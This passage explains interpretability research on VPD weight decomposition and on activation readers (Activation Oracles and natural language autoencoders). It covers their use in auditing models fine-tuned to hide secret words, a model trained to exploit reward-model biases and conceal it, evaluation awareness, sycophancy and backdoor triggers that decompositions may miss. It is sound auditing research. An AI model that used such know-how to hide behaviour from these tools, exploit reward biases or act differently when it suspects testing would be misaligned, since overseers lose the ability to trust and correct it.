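Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with ordinary transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured the rise in loss. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD gave a smaller rise at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting sparsity. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each block's output, so VPD has an advantage when the test measures final loss. Its overall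 lead disappeared when the methods were trained on matched objectives, though it held up better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

The clearest difference was in feature splitting. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the 9,972 above) as the maximum number allowed grew from half to four times the original. Transcoders used nearly all their entries whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

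VPD doesn't necessarily find the same components each time, even if their number is stable. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports average cosine similarities of only about 0.5 between the best-matching components from two VPD runs on this model with different seeds. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism that copies a whole plane of activations has no single correct pair of directions, much like the SAE features that shared a plane. But incomplete training and small departures from the original mechanism can also make runs differ, and the similarity score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

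Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to measure how understandable the components are. A language model is given several texts on which a component is active and one on which it isn't, and has to find the odd one out. VPD components did about as well as ordinarily trained transcoder features, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Ignoring them seems fair, because also removing the components below that threshold raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

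### Mechanisms that span attention heads

Unlike neurons, VPD components also cover attention. Each head decides how much one token attends to another by comparing a query, which it computes from the first token, with a key from the second. If x and y are the two tokens' residual streams, substituting the components into the head's query and key matrices gives

score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y), summed over all pairs of a query component q and a key component k

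This leaves out a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. A pair contributes a lot when x contains what the query component reads, y contains what the key component reads, and the two write similar vectors in that head. Because one component can write to several heads, the sum can reveal mechanisms that a head-by-head analysis would split up.

Researchers usually attribute attention to the previous token, for example, to a "previous token head", and the model's second layer has one. But VPD finds a query component and a key component in that layer that are needed on nearly every token and favour recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had much of it. Removing any other query component in that layer made no visible difference.

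Another query component shows how importance differs from activation. It responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems", but it is usually needed only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is". This is because a query has an effect only if some earlier token has a matching key, and the key components it works with respond to those words. A description based on activation, such as "linking verbs", would be accurate but would omit the need for one of these earlier words. The mechanism is also fairly crude, since it sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

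### Six components or 150

To trace a whole computation, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The princess lost" and looked for the components behind its prediction of "her", to which it assigned a probability of 0.586. They kept the components fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction, then used gradients to estimate how strongly each remaining component influenced the others.

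Two main pathways lead to the prediction "her". One starts at "princess", where MLP components in the first layer pass on information that includes femaleness. Attention in the last layer, which generally attends to the previous token, carries this information to "lost". Removing the final component of this pathway from the full model changes the prediction to "his". The other pathway detects that "lost" is a verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

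The number of components in the explanation depends heavily on the test. If all the others are switched off, six components are enough, and they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But an optimizer that can switch some of the others back on can push that probability below 0.0005. When the search includes adversarial masks, the explanation needs 150 components, and "her" keeps a probability of 0.443 under attack.

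The six components belong almost entirely to the two main pathways, so the small circuit correctly shows where the information flows, but it leaves out the parts that hold back other predictions. In general, researchers who look for circuits by switching off everything they can risk explaining a simpler model than the one they started with.

A similar prompt supports the account of the first pathway. For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his". Of the 150 components, 95 reappear in the same positions, but the ones that carry femaleness don't. When run on the princess prompt with only the six main components from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his", so male pronouns may be the default unless something marks the subject as female.

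### Editing the weights by hand

If a component does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a component in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the vector it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces.

The edit worked, but LoRA, an ordinary fine-tuning method that learns a small low-rank change to a matrix from examples, made the same change with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more on other text. The researchers also say they chose an easy case, because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to emoticons.

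Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit in a 12-layer model that had memorised two standard lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They found two pairs of components that seemed to store the endings of these lines. Within each pair, they adjusted the lengths of the vectors that the components write, then swapped the vectors. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little change to most other text.

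The swap is better evidence than deleting the endings would be. VPD trains its components so that unneeded ones can be removed safely, but the training doesn't reward components for still working after a researcher rewires them. The researchers tried the swap only on these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts. But short memorised phrases are much easier to edit than knowledge that a model uses in many contexts.

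### When removable doesn't mean unused

VPD treats a component as unused if removing it preserves the model's output. This criterion fails when a network has a backup mechanism. Suppose that, on some inputs, two mechanisms can each produce the right answer alone. Training can lower the penalty by giving one an importance of 1 and the other an importance of 0, since any mask on the second preserves the output. The explanation then omits the second mechanism, although it runs on all those inputs and would still produce the right answer if the first were removed.

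Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrated this with a small model that copies a number. They often switched off one of its two attention layers during training, so that it learned to copy in each. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate components. In a language model, they found signs of similar gaps in a decomposition of CSS code, though not in the numpy and pandas case. Their test can assess only a small fraction of components, so it doesn't show how common backups are. Backups matter most for attempts to erase knowledge, which fail if even one copy survives. Missing components would also weaken Linsefors's argument from VPD that neurons aren't in superposition.

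The adversarial test can also fail in the opposite way. When mechanisms are in superposition, an optimizer can keep the positive interference from unrelated mechanisms and remove the negative interference, as in the example of the 100 pairs. A network that passed a perfect test of this kind would have to count nearly everything as used.

To limit this problem, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate decompositions with the same r for every text in a batch, so that the optimizer has to find defects that show up across many texts. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, and suggest asking which components researchers would realistically want to remove. The choice also affects the princess example, where the search found 150 components using four steps of adversarial optimization and a chosen penalty. Different settings would probably give a different number.

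### What counts as a simple mechanism

Parameter decomposition also assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls this parameter linearity and found that it roughly holds in its toy networks. VPD also assumes that rank-one components are good building blocks, so larger mechanisms have to be reassembled from several components. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering method for this but rarely used it, because most single components already made sense. The method groups components only if they are needed on the same tokens, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts work on different tokens.

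One rank-one component can also hold two mechanisms. In some decompositions, a component did one thing when its input pointed along v and something unrelated when the input pointed the other way, much like the two poles of a neuron. The importance penalty gives no reason to separate the two, so VPD has a further penalty on components that many tokens need:

Σ s log₂(1 + s), summed over all components

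Here, s is a component's total |g|ᵖ over a batch. If the component is needed on 500 tokens, this penalty is about 4,480. Splitting it into two components, each needed on 250 tokens, lowers the total to about 3,990 but leaves the ordinary importance penalty unchanged.

The researchers think of an explanation as a description that should be as short as possible. VPD's penalties keep down the number and frequency of the components an input needs, but the researchers don't claim that these penalties measure the description's length correctly. An explanation also has to cover how the components' outputs interact at the neurons' nonlinear functions, which can be complicated even when the components are few and simple. The princess circuit doesn't describe these interactions, because gradients estimate how much one component influences another, not the function that connects them.

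### Dependence on the training text

The two-by-two example showed that the best split depends on the inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey found that decomposing a model on a narrow set of text can make the components useless elsewhere. They ran an ordinary decomposition on only the numpy and pandas prompts. The components reproduced both endings correctly, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model on other text. The two prompts reach only a small part of activation space, so the components could do anything outside it.

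Targeted decomposition trains on a chosen set of prompts and on general text at the same time. The components alone must explain the chosen prompts, while on general text the remainder of the weights stays switched on and handles everything else. This made it possible to remove the numpy and pandas components with almost no side effects. Extracting the components that the four-layer model uses for CSS code took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these 1,638 components still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on other languages.

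A decomposition of the whole model has the same weakness on inputs that its training text doesn't cover. If a model behaves differently only after a rare trigger phrase, the text may never contain that phrase, and then nothing in the training would give the behaviour its own component. Someone could check all 9,972 components without finding the behaviour.

### Larger models

The largest model in these experiments has about 85 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices, and Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed it for only two prompts. Frontier models are several orders of magnitude larger, and the compute required is one obstacle to decomposing them. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance for the four-layer model has about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices being decomposed.

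The quality of the components may also get worse. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran VPD on one matrix from each of three models and scored the results with intruder detection, where guessing gives 0.2. They compared VPD with a transcoder, treating each feature's encoder and decoder vectors as a rank-one component, and with their own method, ASPD.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
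|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

ASPD learns SAE-style features of the residual stream and switches each weight component on only when its matching feature is active. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. On Qwen, removing the ASPD components linked to one feature was 6.7 times as targeted as removing random components, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

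The comparison may understate VPD's performance. Cao and colleagues weighted VPD's loss terms the same way in all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance penalty usually needs retuning for each new model. Ignoring importances below 0.1 also raised VPD's score on GPT-2 small to 0.53, although it barely helped on the two larger models.

ASPD also drops VPD's central requirement, that components be trained to be removable in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added a random-mask version of that requirement to the transcoder, its score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. They still think the requirement is valuable, since it should prevent feature splitting and make edits more reliable, but they leave open whether components that meet it can be found in larger models.

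## Language models that read activations

A direction, feature or weight component has no name when a researcher finds it, so someone has to work out what it stands for, usually from the texts that activate it. Activation readers, language models that take another model's activations as input, skip this step by answering in ordinary sentences.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

Once a transformer has converted its tokens to vectors, it works only with vectors, so it can also take in a vector that didn't come from a token. A researcher runs the model under study, the target, on some text and records an activation at one of its layers. The reader model's prompt contains a placeholder, such as a question mark, and the researcher changes the residual stream at that position to carry the activation. The reader model's attention heads can then use the activation as they would any word.

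Early methods such as Patchscopes and SelfIE read activations with ordinary language models that had no training for the task. *LatentQA*, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt first released in 2024, introduced such training. They generated a large set of activations paired with questions and answers and fine-tuned a model to give the answers.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activation v after the reader's second layer, using the formula

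h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

Here h is the residual stream at the placeholder, and ‖h‖ is its length. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). Any positive multiple of v gives the same result, so the reader receives the activation's direction but not its length. In the earlier example with cats and happiness, a text with both concepts at full strength had the activation (1.6, 0.8). A text with both at half strength would have (0.8, 0.4), and this reader would receive the same input for both texts.

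### A million questions with known answers

An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of added weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Write the tokens just before or after the activation |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a review is positive |
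| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer a question about the assistant's instructions, such as what tone it should use |

Training is cheap. An oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took about ten hours on one H100 GPU.

In all three tasks, the answer comes from text that the target has read or is about to read. To test whether oracles can do more, Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned to conceal information. In one test, based on the game Taboo, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. They prompted the model to reveal the word, recorded its activations while it avoided doing so, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, models followed an instruction without revealing it, and the oracle recovered the instruction 59%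 of the time, compared with 52%.

Although their training included no activations from fine-tuned models, the oracles did at least as well on three of four auditing tasks as every other method, including ones that only prompt the model. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even when they have little evidence.

### Training on reconstruction

Question-and-answer training works only where researchers already know the answers. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. One, the verbalizer V, reads an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to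 rebuild the activation. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that V writes for h

This is the reconstruction part of an SAE's loss, with a passage of English in place of the list of feature strengths. To report the quality of the reconstruction, they use the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

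The four texts about cats and happiness show how a partial description scores. Their activations were (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8), and their average squared distance from the mean is 0.5. Suppose the description only ever mentions whether there is a cat. The best reconstruction is then (1.3, 0.4) with a cat and (0.3, 0.4) without one. The average squared error is 0.25, so the FVE is 0.5. (Real NLAs first scale every activation to length 1, which this example leaves out.)

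An untrained verbalizer has never received an activation in its prompt and writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text (about 500,000, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*) and writes a summary of what it imagines a language model would be thinking at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

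The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning, because a gradient can't pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to the original. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the way it wrote at the start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression. The FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

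The reconstruction loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. With the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

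If a description captures something the target uses, editing the description should make it possible to change what the target does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 completed with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme.

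The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the scaled difference to the target's activation:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Once α reached 0.5, a push half as long as the activation, the rabbit disappeared from the model's lines and the model mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

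The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt included the information that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, though the edit had changed only the consequence of giving an even number. This is better evidence that the description captured something upstream of the answer. But the setting is fragile. Changing the size of the reward dramatically changed the model's behaviour, and the result couldn't be reproduced through the public version of the model.

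These interventions each test a few words of a long description. The reconstruction score is the only check on the rest, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* treats a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a high score shows only that the description is enough to pick out the activation. A word that picks out the right region of activation space scores just as well even if it describes that region wrongly.

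In the cat example, the verbalizer could write "dog" for every cat, and the FVE would still be 0.5 if the reconstructor learned to turn "dog" into (1.3, 0.4). Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that, in general, relabelling the descriptions consistently and adjusting the reconstructor to match leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person reading the descriptions will learn the truth from them.

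### English as the unit

Activation readers have no fixed dictionary, so a researcher doesn't have to choose its size or worry about one feature splitting into eleven. But the researcher is still choosing a unit, which is whatever a short English text can express using concepts the activation reader already has. The openly released verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation. A concept that takes a paragraph to explain may not fit alongside the others, and one that has no name may not appear at all.

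The warm start also shapes an NLA's unit. For the warm start, Claude is prompted for the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next words, the last of which must describe the end of the text. NLA descriptions keep this form throughout training, as short paragraphs with topic headings about genre, style and what is likely to come next. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which other researchers started an NLA on deliberately implausible claims. This NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Much of what a description contains therefore depends on the starting point, which has little effect on the reconstruction score.

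The question put to an oracle determines the unit. Researchers can ask about exactly what they care about, but the question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the target believes a user is Russian may simply guess yes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about ten percentage points. An NLA gets no such cue from a question, so the researchers give more weight to what it mentions unprompted.

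### Recovering the text instead

A reader can answer correctly without finding anything beyond the text. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby words, and an oracle spends most of its training predicting those words. The oracle can therefore reconstruct the text and answer from that, which is called text inversion. The researcher already has the text, so an answer obtained this way adds nothing.

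Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how far text inversion could explain earlier successes. They used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A reader trained with the LatentQA method averaged 64% on activations from Llama 3.1, and the same language model also averaged 64% when given only the text. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from activations, and gave a model only these imperfect reconstructions. This matched Patchscopes on half of the question types and the LatentQA reader on most of them.

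A method designed for text inversion can beat readers trained to answer questions. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild the source text from one activation, then had another model answer questions from the rebuilt text. On Llama 3.1, this method scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an Activation Oracle. All the questions were about the source text, so the scores don't show whether any of the methods can find other information in an activation.

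Readers can also answer from their own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a target model on facts about invented people, including invented foods and countries, and gave the readers its activations for a prompt that mentioned a person. The readers got none of these facts right. In the reverse test, they trained the reader, but not the target, on the facts. The LatentQA reader's answers matched the facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Each kind had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches would have been chance.

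Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they assigned real foods and countries to invented people, and got better results. Their oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from open models, up from about 5% without training. They recovered 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. So the oracles' answers include some knowledge that exists only in the target's weights, but not much.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) gives the most thorough criticism. It tested the released oracles for Qwen3 on problems unlike their training data, and a judge rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. On three tasks where text inversion couldn't help, the oracles performed at or near chance. In one of these tasks, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it, but it kept giving the same few numbers, such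 as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

Another of these tasks kept the words the same and varied the information the target had. The researchers wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one with essential information missing, such as a swimming pool's length and width. They then looked for neutral phrases that the target wrote while working on both versions, like "That means we only need to". The oracle received the activations for the same phrase from both versions, and in 53 of 54 cases it gave the same answer for both. It never identified what was missing. When the problem was complete, it still reported missing information 59% of the time. The test assumes that activations at such phrases reflect the difference between the versions, which they may not always do.

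Some of the failures come from how researchers use the oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right only half the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in a sycophantic case than in an ordinary one 83% of the time. This only partly accounts for the failures, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same ranking measure in their own sycophancy test and got 60%.

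Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two, then write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. They also used activations from several neighbouring layers, trained on text the target had written, and inserted the activations more strongly. On AObench, their new set of tests for oracles, the score above chance rose from 0.24 to 0.44, and the new questions produced the largest single gain. They describe the improvement in capability as marginal, but the oracles became noticeably less vague and easier to use.

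### Same text, different answers

Text inversion can't explain a reader that gives different answers for the same text, and Jakkli and colleagues found a case of this in the same study. They steered the target towards talking like a pirate, but so weakly that its output hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift from the activations, while a language model that read only the output did not. The oracle also did better than a text-only model at choosing from four reasons why the target was about to change course, with 66% right against 47%. That test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

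*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models for the Taboo game, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave the three versions of a model identical prompts that contained none of these words, and read the activations with the NLA for the original model. The descriptions included a version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions in the shared text, and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%.

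The text and the verbalizer were the same each time, so the difference must come from the activations rather than from text inversion or the verbalizer's own knowledge. However, fine-tuning a model to focus on one word may leave an unusually strong trace, and the word was still missing from at least three quarters of the descriptions. The result shows that these NLAs can read something other than the text, but it doesn't show which of their claims come from doing so.

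NLAs may also bring out information that the target has but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen did better with a few NLA descriptions than with the text itself. But the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 does far better from the text alone, so the text does contain clues, and the verbalizer may have worked out part of the answer from them. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the secret words.

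### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on activations from the suspect model was not the best at reading that model, though an auditor might expect it to be. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B for the Taboo game, trained an oracle on each copy's activations, and asked the oracles for the secret words.

| Activations used to train the oracle | Secret words named exactly |
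|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for models that give hints and had no other fine-tuning data. For models trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the gaps were smaller.

A probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle, but the oracle's later layers didn't turn it into an answer. Removing the oracle's added weights from its middle layers partly restored the word. When a target had two secret words, each oracle tended to miss only the one from its own training. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it left a trace in nearly every training activation but rarely helped answer the training questions.

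This would be a serious problem for an audit, since an oracle trained on the audited model could miss the hidden topic that is most persistent in that model's activations. Reading those activations with an oracle trained on the original model avoids the problem, and the result with the three secret words shows that a similar approach works for NLAs. But Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five secret words, so it isn't clear how common blind spots are.

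### Confabulation

Activation readers also write things that are false, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. In one example, the NLA wrote that a text about Korean historical records referred to a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

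When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked individual claims against the text, claims about the text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

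They advise reading descriptions for their themes, trusting a specific claim more when it recurs across several tokens, and checking whatever can be checked against the text. They also recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. These rules are sensible, but the evidence for them covers only claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about what the model suspects or intends in the same way, and those are the claims an auditor needs an NLA for.

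The reconstruction score offers little protection against false claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a false alternative. Reconstruction got noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases. This is a lower bound, because a similar test had only a 28% detection rate for a topic that the activation certainly contained. If the test missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be around 7%. Reconstruction held up when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but collapsed when he masked the content words, so the score mainly reflects the gist of a description.

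The results were worse on artificial data, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the descriptions contained false statements that the reconstruction relied on. A separately trained reconstructor hardly used those statements when it read the same descriptions. This is the "dog" for "cat" problem, though observed only in a toy setting.

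Denamganaï measured how much a description helps a reader tell true accounts from false ones. A language model wrote a short true account of a conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two details, and another model tried to pick out the true one. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, the second model scored 12% with NLA descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored between 92% and 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for working out which conversation an account was about, so they are far better evidence of a conversation's subject than of its details.

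Researchers can reduce confabulation, but each method has a drawback. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but the filter kept only 19% of the answers and discarded more than half of the correct ones. It also can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time, like the arithmetic answers of 10 and 12. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded NLAs for true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims much more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when they did it throughout training.

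### Audits

Anthropic already uses NLAs to examine models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and before the prompt contained any obvious hint of it. This led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found some that did. The researchers only needed the descriptions to work out where to look, so it didn't matter much whether every detail was right.

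In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide this. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known biases.

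Agents with an NLA could sometimes find what connected the model's habits without seeing the training data. Agents with an SAE found features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the connection between them. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the NLA agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, four to five times as often as the baselines. When agents could search the pretraining data, they found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA didn't help.

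The success also does not clearly show that the verbalizer read the concept from the activation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights contained the fictional study. The study may have come from those weights, with the activation pointing only to a related habit. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the suspect model either way. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases, while those from an NLA trained two thirds of the way through named individual habits but not their common cause.

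NLAs have also helped to show when a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the measure is sensitive to errors. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged.

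The researchers therefore compared conditions instead of relying on the absolute figures. The rate rose when they steered the model towards believing it was being tested and fell when they steered it the other way. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic also usually lowered it. The measure is thus useful for comparing evaluations, though it doesn't show how strongly the model suspects a test.

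The compute required limits all of these uses. Anthropic's NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. But on three of four datasets, Torrielli and colleagues kept about 96% of the success of reading every position by reading only 5% of them, chosen by their place in the chat format.

### What the descriptions leave out

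An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and the score doesn't show what that variance contains. Some of it may be unimportant, such as interference between concepts. But as with an SAE, a model with a high score could still miss something as small and influential as the J-space.

Rare concepts are especially easy to miss. Suppose that one text in a thousand also involves deception, and that the network stores it at strength 1 along a third axis, at right angles to cat and happy. Deception then adds about 0.001 to a total variance of 0.5. A verbalizer that never mentioned deception would lose only 0.2% of the variance, so one that left 20% unexplained could be omitting about a hundred such concepts.

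Useful information can also disappear from the descriptions while the FVE rises. Bazzani and Mossing found that early in training, NLAs got better at mentioning the method behind a mathematical answer or a book's historical period, but then got worse. They suggest that other details, such as words from the text, improve the reconstruction more and displace this information. Some information is also easier to find at layers other than the one an NLA was trained on. For several of the secret words, an NLA did better with activations from earlier layers.

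In at least one case, the activation contained information that the NLA descriptions left out. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt to find out whether the hint changed their answers. A linear probe could tell from the activation whether it had, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off).

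Activation readers might also find information that probes and SAEs miss. A reader passes the activation through many nonlinear layers, so it could detect information that isn't stored along any direction. This advantage would be larger if networks store more of their information nonlinearly. But the reader's description wouldn't reveal how the network stores that information.

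## Evidence for and against linear representation

Probes, steering vectors and SAEs all rely on some form of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues count five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, in order to justify a method. Researchers have also found several concepts that don't seem to fit the hypothesis.

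### What would count against it

The strong form of the hypothesis is that a network represents every concept it uses as a direction in activation space, and the weak form is that this is true only of some concepts. A single concept that the network uses but doesn't represent as a direction would refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, because every successful probe supports it and a failed probe may just mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept, as with the black and white pieces in Othello. Lee and colleagues doubt that something so hard to falsify should be called a hypothesis. They recommend making claims about a particular model, layer, concept and dataset, because an experiment can contradict such claims.

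There is plenty of evidence for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. One survey lists linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude and longitude of places, among others. It also describes a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations of relations between things that often appear together, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. Two of the main mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding, so the evidence for earlier layers is largely experimental.

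Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence against the strong form in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They split the hypothesis differently, into the claims that each concept lies along a line and that activations are sparse sums of concepts, and they dispute only the first claim.

### Seven days on a circle

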